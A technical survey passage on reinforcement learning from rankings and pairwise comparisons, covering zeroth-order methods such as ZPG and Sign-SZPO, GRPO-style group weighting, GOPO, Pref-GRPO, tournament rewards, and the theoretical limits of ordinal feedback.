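The proof for ZO-RankSGD assumes an error-free ranking of policies by expected return. Zhang and Ying object that a judge who watches episodes can't supply one. The problem is worst for small perturbations, which make the policies nearly equal without reducing the randomness in their returns. If one policy's expected return is higher by 0.1 and both policies' returns have a standard deviation of 1 across episodes, the better policy produces the better episode only 53% of the time.

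Their alternative, zeroth-order policy gradient or ZPG, estimates how much better the altered policy is. Each update goes as follows:

1. Pick a random direction v of length one and make an altered policy at distance μ along it.
2. Run N pairs of episodes, each with one episode from the current policy and one from the altered policy.
3. Ask M judges about each pair and record the share p who prefer the altered policy's episode.
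4. Turn each share into a gap in return by running the link function backwards, and average the gaps over the N pairs.
5. Multiply the average gap by d/μ to estimate the gradient along v, and move the parameters accordingly.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fourth step computes the gap as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of judges who prefer the altered policy's episode. If p is 60%, 45% and 55% in three pairs, the gaps are 0.41, −0.20 and 0.20, and their average is 0.14. A unanimous vote would give an infinite gap, so ZPG first moves extreme shares away from 0 and 1. In the experiments, shares were kept between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the gap to between −6.9 and 6.9.

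The fifth step multiplies any error in the average gap by d/μ. With 100 parameters and μ = 0.1, this factor is 1,000, so an error of 0.01 in the average gap becomes an error of 10 in the gradient estimate. ZPG therefore needs a moderate μ, whereas an ordinary zeroth-order method with exact numbers can use a tiny one.

Zhang and Ying prove that the squared length of the remaining gradient is on average at most of order

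Hd/T + d²·√(log M)/√M + H·d·√d/√N

where H is the number of steps in an episode and T the number of updates. The first term comes from searching in random directions for a limited time. The second comes from having a limited number of judges per pair. Errors in p do not cancel out when the link function is a curve, because the curve stretches errors on one side more than on the other. The third term comes from luck in the episodes. More judges cannot reduce it, since they all watch the same two episodes. To halve either the second or the third term, one needs about four times as many judges or episodes.

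The main experiment used a five-by-five grid, with random rewards or penalties on about half of the squares. The agent started in the middle and took 20 steps, and 40% of the time it moved opposite to its chosen direction. After training, ZPG's average return was 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO, a standard algorithm, using a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons using a formula that assumes a predictable environment, averaged −4.13, and a version that keeps collecting new comparisons averaged 1.71. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so ZPG's lead over PPO is modest.

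ZPG used one billion simulated judgements to train a policy with 100 parameters. It made 1,000 updates, each using 1,000 pairs of episodes, with 1,000 simulated judges per pair. In another test with a much smaller panel (the paper gives its size as 100 in one place and 200 in another), the final return hardly changed, but returns fluctuated more during training. Zhang and Ying name the large number of judgements as a limitation and suggest replacing people with AI judges.

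### Without knowing the link function

ZPG needs the correct link function, which nobody knows for a real judge. A follow-up, *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), drops this requirement by ignoring the size of the gap in return between the current and the altered policy. The judges vote on pairs of episodes from the two policies, and the majority decides which policy wins. If the altered policy wins, the parameters move along its random direction, and if it loses, they move the opposite way by the same amount. The link function must still be smooth and symmetrical, and it must rise with the gap.

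A majority vote can favor the worse policy no matter how many judges take part. Suppose the current policy always gets a return of 15, while the altered one gets 16 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The altered policy is worse on average, at 14.4, but a judge who makes no mistakes would prefer it in 90% of the pairs. The proof handles this by having the judge compare the average returns of batches of D episodes. The smallest difference between policies that such votes can reliably detect is at most of order H/√D. Large batches would help, but Zhang and Ying prefer small ones because people may not be able to average many episodes in their heads.

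The method was tested on Half Cheetah and a one-legged hopping robot, using neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. All methods started from a policy trained to imitate an expert and received a single comparison of two episodes between updates. The simulated judge followed either the logistic link function, which ZPG, DPO and the reward model assume, or a linear one, which violates that assumption. The table gives the average return of the final policy over 50 runs.

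| Method | Half Cheetah, logistic | Half Cheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| DPO with new comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

With the expected link function, using the size of the gap gave ZPG at most a small advantage. With the other link function, ZPG lost about 390 points on Half Cheetah and 250 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying explain that the wrong link function still gives ZPG the right direction but the wrong step length. They also acknowledge that one episode per policy was enough because these simulated robots behave almost deterministically. In a more random task, a single comparison would be much less reliable.

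Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization*, extend the method to federated learning, in which several devices train one shared policy. A central server draws a random +1 or −1 for each of the d parameters. Each of K devices changes only its own block of parameters, runs episodes, asks its own panel of judges whether the result is better or worse, and reports the answer as one bit. The policy then moves along the signs in the blocks judged better and against them in the blocks judged worse. With five devices there are 2⁵ = 32 possible updates per round instead of two. A round takes only d + K bits of communication, and no device has to calculate a gradient.

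For a fixed total number of episodes, the error bound does not depend on K, so adding devices saves time but does not reduce the number of episodes needed. Experiments on four simulated robots were consistent with this. With 15 devices and a fifteenth of the rounds, Half Cheetah reached 4,425, compared with 4,395 on one device, and the results for the swimmer and the hopper were also within the margin of error. A walking robot did somewhat better with 15 devices, reaching 2,651 compared with 2,434.

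These experiments did not test the hardest part of learning. PPO had already trained all the policies, each panel had 100 simulated judges, and an extra panel rejected any update that made the policy look worse. For Half Cheetah and the walker, Wang and colleagues also had to let the judges compare averages of four episodes, because the returns before and after a perturbation overlapped too much.

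### Why the cost grows with the number of parameters

Every bound in this section contains d, the number of parameters, because a comparison tests one random direction, and in a space with many dimensions nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. In ZO-RankSGD, an update from a single comparison has an average uphill part of 1.13 on a steady slope, whatever the value of d. The update's total length is about √(2d), so the uphill part is a smaller share of it when d is larger. The last column of the table shows how many independent comparisons one must average before the uphill part is as long as the sideways part.

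| Policy | Parameters | Uphill share of one comparison's update | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, weighted sum | 18 | 19% | 28 |
| Half Cheetah, weighted sum | 108 | 8% | 170 |
| Half Cheetah, neural network | about 5,700 | 1% | about 9,000 |

That is about 1.6 comparisons per parameter. At that rate, one accurate update for a network with a billion parameters would take 1.6 billion comparisons. Rankings lower the number of episodes needed, but not the dependence on d. For ZPG, the bound on the total number of judgements grows with the eighth power of d, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the bound by 256. CMA-ES also has to store how every parameter varies with every other. Tang and colleagues left it out of a test with 10,000 parameters because this table would have had 100 million entries and updating it took too long.

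In practice, learning often takes fewer episodes than the number of parameters suggests. Sideways movement does little harm if it changes parameters that hardly affect behaviour, so the number of directions in which the return changes matters more than the total number of parameters. This probably helps explain how a single comparison per update could improve networks with more than 5,000 parameters, though those networks had also first been trained to imitate an expert.

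Random search is inefficient largely because it ignores what happened inside the episodes. It learns only that one set of parameters did better than another. A learner that runs its own policy also knows which actions it took, and it can usually calculate how each parameter affects the probability of those actions. It can then work out a direction in which to change all the parameters at once, without trying random changes.

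## Weighting each episode by its place in the ranking

This kind of learner runs a single policy several times on the same task. The policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the episodes differ and a judge can rank them. The learner makes actions in high-ranked episodes more likely and those in low-ranked episodes less likely. Each episode's place in the ranking determines its weight, which sets how much the learner changes the probabilities of that episode's actions.

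### From returns to a weight per episode

The update comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner knows each episode's return. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the steps. Let p be the probability that the policy produces a given episode, and let R be that episode's return. The expected return is the sum of p × R over all episodes. To raise it, the learner needs its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, written ∇. Only p depends on those parameters, so the gradient is the sum of R × ∇p.

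Nobody can add up all possible episodes, but the identity ∇p = p × ∇log p turns the sum into an average over episodes that the policy actually produces:

gradient = average of R × ∇log p

The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each state that follows. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the environment drop out, because the policy's parameters do not affect them. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, what remains is

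gradient = average of R × Σ ∇log π(a|s), summing over the steps of the episode.

The learner therefore needs only ∇log π, the change in parameters that makes an action more likely, and not a model of the environment. Software can calculate ∇log π for any neural network. Estimating the average from a few sampled episodes gives the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

Take a task with a single step, in which the agent goes left or right. The policy has one parameter, z, and goes left with odds of e^z to 1. At present it goes left 60% of the time. Raising z by a small amount raises the log-probability of left by 0.4 times that amount and lowers the log-probability of right by 0.6 times that amount. Suppose episodes A and B went left, with returns of 9 and 8, and C and D went right, with returns of 2 and 1. The estimated gradient is

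(9 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 1.25

It is positive, so z rises and the agent goes left more often. But C and D also had positive returns, so they pushed towards right, though less strongly. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each return, such as the policy's typical return of 5, which changes the four multipliers to 4, 3, −3 and −4. A fixed baseline makes single estimates less noisy and leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇log p averages to zero over all episodes.

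In this formula the return is just a multiplier for each episode. A learner without returns can put another number in its place:

update = average of w × Σ ∇log π(a|s), where w is the episode's weight.

### Why wins minus losses equal the centred rank

One natural weight is the one that Yu uses, an episode's wins minus its losses, divided by its number of opponents. In a group of m episodes, an episode that beats b others loses to the remaining m − 1 − b. Its wins minus its losses come to 2b − (m − 1), and dividing by its m − 1 opponents gives

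w = 2b / (m − 1) − 1

The worst episode has b = 0 and a weight of −1, and the best has b = m − 1 and a weight of 1. Each extra win adds the same amount, so the weights are evenly spaced, and they are by definition the centred ranks. For the group of four they are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. A tie counts as half a win, so if the judge ties B and C, both get a weight of 0.

With these weights, the update to z in the left-or-right task is (1 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.33. With a step size of 1, the chance of going left rises from 60% to 68%. The weights add up to zero, so a baseline is unnecessary.

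The other episodes in the group are independent samples from the same policy. An episode's average result against them is therefore an unbiased estimate of its win rate against the current policy, even in a group of two, though a larger group gives a less noisy estimate. The expected update thus raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. (When outcomes depend on chance, a higher win rate need not mean a higher expected return.)

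For single-step tasks without randomness, Yu proves that training can settle only on a policy whose actions are all equally good, and that such a policy is stable only if those actions are the best available. The probability of the best actions can still fall at first, as Yu found in 3.2% of 200,000 random combinations of rewards and starting policies. This happens when the policy mostly takes a middling action that beats the many bad ones, because that action's probability then grows faster than that of a better action the policy rarely tries.

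### The standardised scores of GRPO

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the obvious method to compare with, since it also weights each episode relative to its group. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models, it first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024. For a language model, an episode is usually one answer to a prompt, and each action is a token, a word or part of a word. GRPO needs a numeric reward for each answer, and its weight is

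w = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

All tokens in an answer get the same weight. GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its weight favours, that token stops contributing to the update, and a penalty discourages drift from the starting model. The ranking methods below change only the weight.

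For returns of 9, 8, 2 and 1, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3.54. The table shows the weights and how they change if episode D returns −100 instead of 1.

| Episode | Return | Centred rank, either case | GRPO, D returns 1 | GRPO, D returns −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| B | 8 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| C | 2 | −0.33 | −0.85 | 0.48 |
| D | 1 or −100 | −1.00 | −1.13 | −1.73 |

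The disaster lowers the group average to −20.25, so C, a poor episode, is now far above average. GRPO therefore makes C's actions more likely, almost as strongly as A's. The order of the episodes and their centred ranks have not changed.

More generally, GRPO's weights stay the same if someone adds a constant to all the returns or multiplies them by a positive number. Centred ranks stay the same under any change that preserves the order, such as squaring these four returns. Unlike the ranks, GRPO's weights reflect that A and B were nearly equal.

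Dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO give larger weights to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never answers correctly, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. If one answer out of eight is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65, but if four are correct, each gets 1. With centred ranks the weights are 1 and 0.57, so the imbalance is smaller but remains.

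When returns are accurate, there is little sign that learning from rankings does better or worse than learning from the returns themselves. Yu compared the two on four simulated control tasks, crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, and found no significant difference on any of them. On the lunar lander, the comparison-based method scored 262 and GRPO with true returns scored 252, close enough to establish equivalence. On the other three tasks, results varied too much between runs to establish it.

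### GOPO: ranking the scores of a reward model

A reward model's scores are less trustworthy than a simulator's returns. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, expect the order of its scores to be more reliable than the gaps between them, since it learns from comparisons. Group ordinal policy optimisation, or GOPO, therefore keeps the order and discards the gaps. If ρ is an answer's rank in a group of m, with 1 for the best, its weight is

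w = 2 − (ρ − 1) × 4 / (m − 1)

This is twice the centred rank. The weights for the group of four are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Choi and colleagues chose the limits of 2 and −2 to match two standard deviations of GRPO's weights.

GOPO still uses a reward model to score every answer, then sorts the scores. The experiments therefore test whether discarding the scores' magnitudes helps, but they can't show whether a learner could do without a reward model. Any bias in the model's order, such as placing long answers too high, carries over into the ranking.

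The policies were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They learned to summarise posts (the TL;DR dataset), to chat (UltraChat) and to follow precise instructions (trained on Tulu-3, tested on the IFEval benchmark). Each training step used 128 prompts with eight answers each, and two publicly available reward models supplied the scores. GPT-5 then compared answers from policies trained with GOPO and GRPO on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The answer that won on most of these five criteria won the comparison. The table shows how often GOPO won at the end of training, averaged over three levels of randomness in the policy's word choice.

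| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 57% |

GOPO is ahead everywhere, but not by much. Choi and colleagues write that a policy trained with GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops, but their own figures contradict this. In chat, the largest model lost more often than it won in five of 24 measurements, and its lowest win rate was 46%.

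GOPO's gain in speed is clearer. On summaries, the largest model needed 100 steps with GOPO to match the score it reached after 200 with GRPO, and the smallest needed 250 instead of 500. At those points, GPT-5 rated the two methods about equal, preferring GOPO 52% of the time. On IFEval, where a program checks whether each answer follows its instructions, the smallest model also reached higher scores at earlier steps with GOPO.

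Part of this speed may come from the size of GOPO's weights. Choi and colleagues prove that the average squared length of the update's random part is proportional to the average squared weight. That average is always 1 for GRPO and 4(m + 1) / (3(m − 1)) for GOPO, where it equals 4 in a group of two, 2.2 in a group of four and 1.7 in the groups of eight used in the experiments, and approaches 1.33 as groups grow. Choi and colleagues connect the larger gradients to faster learning and observe that GOPO's policies moved away from the starting model more quickly.

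But the factor depends on setting the top weight to 2. With centred ranks from −1 to 1, it would be 0.43 in a group of eight, less than half of GRPO's. Larger weights act much like larger steps, and they also reduce the relative effect of the penalty for drifting. The experiments do not separate the effect of larger weights from the benefit of discarding the gaps.

In large groups the comparison reverses, because GOPO's weights never exceed 2 while GRPO's largest weight tends to grow slowly with group size. An outlier can then affect a GRPO update more than a GOPO update.

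### Judging every pair: Pref-GRPO

A judge can also supply the order directly. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for FLUX.1-dev, a model that generates images from text. FLUX.1-dev drew eight images for each prompt, and a second model compared them two at a time and picked the better one. Wang and colleagues call this second model a "pairwise preference reward model", but it acts as a judge, because it never gives an image a score of its own. An image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Pref-GRPO then standardises these shares as GRPO does. If the judge's choices are consistent, the result is the centred rank times a constant, which is 1.53 in a group of eight.

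Wang and colleagues wanted to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the scores. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on scores from the scoring model HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. Training on another scoring model, UnifiedReward, gave unnaturally dark images. They blame an "illusory advantage", in which the scores within a group are nearly equal and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large weights.

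Rankings alone do not stop small score differences from producing large weights. Four images with scores of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81 get GRPO weights of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and standardising their win rates gives the same weights. A ranking gives the best image full weight however small its lead. Rankings can help only if the judge orders the images better than the scores do, or if the scores contain outliers.

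One of the paper's own experiments also suggests this. It used UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts on which a Gemini model checks whether each image matches its prompt.

| Training signal | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev as released) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 |
| Judge's comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 |

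Converting the same scores into win rates added 0.7 points, and replacing the scores with a judge that compares images added another 5.1, so most of the improvement came from better judgements. Wang and colleagues emphasise the conversion more because it visibly reduced the drift towards dark images. This is evidence that win rates make training more stable, even if they add little to the final score.

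The method also tolerated some mistakes, with the score falling only to 67.92 when one comparison in ten was reversed at random. Judging all pairs added a modest amount of time for images. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 in groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 in groups of 16.

### Tournaments for long agent runs

Comparing all pairs takes 28 judgements for eight episodes and 120 for 16. This takes a lot of compute when each episode is a long run of an agent that searches the web and calls other tools. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tried tournaments that need fewer comparisons. Their judge, the language model Qwen3-Max, reads two complete runs, including the reasoning and the tool calls, and scores them side by side. It scores each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time to cancel any preference for the run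 it reads first, and the run with the higher total wins.

They trained Qwen3-8B on travel planning in groups of eight, once with each design. The last column shows how often two language models preferred each resulting policy's plans to reference plans.

| Tournament | Comparisons per group | Preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Every run against one reference run | 7 | 27.8% |
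| Swiss system (runs with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination did almost as well as all pairs for half the comparisons. It works in four steps:

1. The policy produces one run by always choosing its most probable next token, and seven more by sampling at random.
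2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first run, and the scores give a provisional order, the seeding.
3. The runs play a knockout in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on.
4. The final rank depends on how far a run got, with average scores separating runs that went out in the same round.

The seeding matters because two good runs can meet early in a random draw, and one of them then finishes near the bottom. The method converts the ranks to evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0 and standardises them, so the weights are again centred ranks times a constant.

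Larger groups helped a lot. The policy's plans beat the reference 20.8% of the time with groups of two, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. GRPO, using scores from the same judge, reached 16.4%, no better than the model before reinforcement learning. On research tasks that end in a written report, ArenaRL won 64.3% of the time and GRPO 25.2%, counting only the runs that produced a valid report. ArenaRL produced a valid report on 99% of tasks and GRPO on 17%, down from 32% before training.

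Finer distinctions between good reports can hardly explain this last gap, which is very large, since any judge can see that a report is missing. The comparison also changed more than the training method, because the judge scored only the final answer for GRPO but also read the steps leading up to it for ArenaRL. Qwen3-Max was the judge in training and one of the two judges in the final test. Zhang and colleagues checked the final test against human evaluations and found agreement in 73.9% of cases.

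*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with unlucky draws by repeating the tournament. In the simplest version, the judge compares eight reports in pairs, each winner gets a point and advances, and one report wins after seven comparisons. The points are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Half the group is tied at zero, and the second-best report has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round and ending up there too. Running several tournaments with new random draws separates the reports further. The method rescales the total points to run from 0 to 1, adds a point for correct formatting and standardises the sum as GRPO does. In another version, the judge picks the best two reports out of four.

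Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge. After two passes through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.09 on the Deep Research Bench benchmark. Comparing all pairs of reports scored 50.57, and the best of five methods that score each report separately reached 50.71.

The lead is uncertain because 55.09 is the best of ten tournament settings, each from a single training run. The ten averaged 51.8, about one point above the rivals, and four of them did worse than all pairs. Running more tournaments per group did not reliably help. With knockouts in pairs, two tournaments per group gave 52.96, three gave 47.81 and four gave 55.04, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the design. The same Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final test, so the scores partly measure how well the policy learned to match that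 judge's preferences.

The savings in judging are more certain. Three knockouts took 21 judgements per prompt instead of 28, and training took 68 hours instead of 89. Scoring each report separately took only about 11 hours. Scores also let the researchers watch a policy improve during training. Tournament rewards need not rise as the reports get better, because each report competes only with others from the same policy, so Yang and colleagues had to rely on the separate benchmark to tell whether training was working.

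## What a ranking leaves out about size

A centred rank gives a narrow win and a large one the same weight. This matters little when each action always leads to the same result, because ranking the episodes then also ranks the actions. When results depend on chance, an action that usually does slightly better may occasionally do far worse, and a ranking doesn't record how much worse.

### When the more frequent winner is the worse choice

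Yu gives an example with two actions. The safe one is always worth 0. The risky one is worth 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. A judge who makes no mistakes prefers the risky action's episode in 90% of comparisons, so its wins minus losses come to 0.8. Its expected return is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

which is worse than 0. If the policy currently takes the risky action with probability p, that action's average result against the policy's own episodes is 0.8 × (1 − p), while the safe action's is −0.8 × p. The risky action is ahead at every p between 0 and 1, so training on rankings keeps raising p. A loss of 20,000 instead of 20 would make no difference to the training.

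GRPO does no better, even though it receives the actual returns. Yu tested it on a bandit, a task with a single decision per episode. With scores standardised within each group, GRPO settled on the action with the lower mean return in all 20 runs. It chose the safe action only when Yu left out the division by the standard deviation.

For example, in 66% of groups with four episodes of each action, no disaster happens, and GRPO gives the four risky episodes a combined weight of +4. In another 29%, exactly one of the risky episodes is a disaster. This raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 6.8, which shrinks all the weights, so the combined weight is only −1.3. Averaged over all cases, the combined weight is +2.1, so the policy takes more risks. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the average would be −2.2. Because a disaster raises the standard deviation, its weight in a group of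 eight can never fall below −2.65, however large the loss. Even a loss of 20 million would leave the average at about +2.1.

The mistake requires lopsided outcomes, such as a rare disaster or a rare jackpot. If the returns of two actions follow independent normal distributions, the action with the higher mean return wins more than half of their comparisons. Outcomes can also vary because the policy picks its later actions at random. Yu generated 300 random tasks with no chance in the environment and compared 5,011 pairs of actions under such policies. The comparison-based update put 2.1% of the pairs in the wrong order.

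### Outcomes and gambles

A policy is a gamble over episodes, and ranking the episodes does not settle which policy is better. Suppose that a person can compare any two gambles, that their preferences are transitive, that tiny changes in the odds never reverse a clear preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which they prefer. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that each outcome then has a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Only the zero point and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary.

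Preferences between outcomes that are certain cannot determine how much better one outcome is than another. In the table, the three judges all rank winning 1 above 0 and 0 above the loss, but they differ on how bad the loss is.

| Value of the loss | Average value of the risky action | Success rate at which it equals the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.4 | 83% |
| −9 | 0 | 90% |
| −20 | −1.1 | 95% |

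All three would rank any group of episodes identically, yet one should take the risky action, one should be indifferent and one should avoid it. Telling them apart requires asking how likely success must be before each would take the risk, which is a question about gambles and therefore about policies.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, apply this argument to language models. A model faces many prompts, and training can rarely make it the best on all of them. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another words its answers slightly better on two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model does better on two of the three prompts but is worth far less overall. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which of two answers is better can always find the best available model,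 because two people can agree on every comparison and still prefer different models.

If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, rankings would be enough to identify it, so the result matters only where training improves answers to some prompts and worsens answers to others. To check whether this happens, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out prompts while training a model with DPO. Training reduced the overall loss, a measure of the model's error, but on 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started. This evidence is indirect because the loss measures how well the model fits the labels, not how good its answers are.

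Their remedy is to ask judges how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five people gave more than 25,000 such amounts, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that generous and stingy judges counted equally. Replacing an error code with a full answer about data structures was worth 6.34 on this scale, and a more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

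Nobody paid, so the amounts are hypothetical. A model trained on them predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain more than noise, though the gap is unsurprising because only the first model had learned from amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts.

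### What different comparisons reveal

Whether a learner can recover sizes without asking for them depends on what the judge compares and on whether the judge makes mistakes.

| What the judge does | What the learner can find out about the risky action |
|---|---|
| Ranks single episodes without mistakes | It wins 90% of the time, but a loss of 20 looks the same as a loss of 5 |
| Ranks policies by expected return | It is worse than the safe action, but not by how much |
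| Compares single episodes, with mistakes that follow a known link function | How large each gap is, from how often the judge errs |

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the best policy can be impossible to determine from error-free comparisons of single episodes.

Rankings of policies by expected return, which Tang and colleagues assume, avoid the problem because the judge has already weighed the rare disaster against the frequent gains. These rankings still don't show how the outcomes vary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that they stay the same under any change to the distribution of rewards that preserves its mean. This doesn't matter if the learner's only goal is to maximise expected return.

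In practice a judge can only estimate a policy's expected return, for example by watching a batch of episodes from each policy. In Yu's example, a batch of six risky episodes beats six safe ones 53% of the time, but a batch of seven beats seven safe ones only 48% of the time. The safe action therefore wins most comparisons between batches of seven, but only if the judge supplies the missing information about size by correctly recognizing that one disaster outweighs six small gains.

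When the judge's mistakes follow a known link function, the learner can work out the sizes itself. Zhang and Ying do this in ZPG by running the link function backwards. Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that supplies rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the episode as a fixed reference.
2. For each new episode, check whether all the reward functions that fit the judge's earlier answers roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, use that value as its reward.
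3. If they disagree, have the judge compare the episode with the reference many times, run the link function backwards on the share of wins, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

The learner then provably needs no more episodes than with numeric rewards, as long as the algorithm tolerates small errors in those rewards. The number of judgements depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long training lasts.

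Large gaps are hard to estimate from rankings. The bound on the number of judgements grows with the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope. Under Bradley-Terry, a bound that allows for gaps of up to 10 is about 30 million times larger than if the slope were 1/4 everywhere, as it is for near-ties. In Yu's example the disaster is 20 worse than the safe outcome, and a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer it only once in about 485 million comparisons. If that preference never appears in the data, the learner can infer that the gap is large, but not whether it is 12 or 20.

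A more erratic judge would therefore be more informative here, up to a point. A judge who is nearly always right reveals the order of the values but not the gaps between them, and one who answers almost at random reveals little about either. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of values estimated from rankings, for values between −1 and 1. The part of the bound that depends on the judge's temperature τ is about 49 million at τ = 0.1, 14 at τ = 1, and 44 at τ = 10.

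### How much depends on the link function

All of this assumes that the learner has the right link function. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learner does not know which of just two candidates is right, the best policy can again be impossible to determine. The two standard models show how this can happen. The table gives the gap that each model implies for the same rate of mistakes, with the scales set so that the models give the same result at a gap of 1.

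| How often the judge prefers the worse episode | Gap under Bradley-Terry | Gap under Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Suppose an action gains 1 nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a disaster that judges prefer to the safe outcome once in a million comparisons. Its average value is −0.5 under Bradley-Terry and +0.1 under Thurstone, so the two models lead to opposite policies from the same data. Comparing the gain with the disaster could show which model is right, but judges would prefer the disaster so rarely that this would take many millions of comparisons.

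Experiments with moderate gaps suggest that a wrong link function usually does limited damage. Zhang and Ying repeated their grid experiment with judges who followed a Weibull link function, which is lopsided, so the order of presentation affects how easily judges recognise the better episode. The reward model still assumed Bradley-Terry, and the return of the policy trained on it fell from 1.80 to 1.72, which is within the margin of error of 0.09. In their later tests on simulated robots, the wrong link function also hurt ZPG only moderately. Neither experiment contained rare disasters, where the models differ most.

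Whitfill and Slocum raise a more basic objection, that how often people choose one answer over another may reflect how obvious the difference is rather than how important it is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a glaring spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry would assign both improvements about the same size. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets compare each pair of answers only once, so the learner has to infer the frequency from similar pairs.

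They also argue against Bradley-Terry on the grounds that the amounts people would pay do not follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weaker, because the model describes how judgements of one pair vary and makes no prediction about how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

### Learning from rankings of past averages

A learner can also make up for the missing sizes by trying each option many times, if the judge keeps track of the results. *Bandits with Ranking Feedback* (Maran, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which gives a random reward from a fixed distribution. The learner never sees the rewards, but after each round it receives a ranking of the options by their average reward so far. The goal is therefore to find the option with the highest mean reward, which may not be the one that wins most often. With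 enough tries, Yu's risky action would drop below the safe one in such a ranking.

When a learner sees numeric rewards, its regret on a given problem can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Maran and colleagues prove that this is impossible when the learner sees only rankings. An option that has led the ranking from the start may be far better than the runner-up or barely better. The learner can tell that the two are close only if they change places, and there is always some chance that they never do. It therefore has to keep testing the runner-up more often than it would if it saw the numbers.

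The extra regret is small. One of their algorithms tests every option at a slightly faster than logarithmic rate and otherwise picks the leader, and its regret grows only slightly faster than the logarithm. Another keeps regret to about √T over T rounds, however close the options are, if payments follow a normal distribution. Testing all options equally and then committing to the leader gives regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is a regret of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the √T algorithm. No single algorithm can have the best possible guarantee of both kinds.

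### When the payoffs change over time

These guarantees fail if the rewards can change arbitrarily. Maran and colleagues prove that every algorithm's regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues extend the result to judges who make some mistakes.

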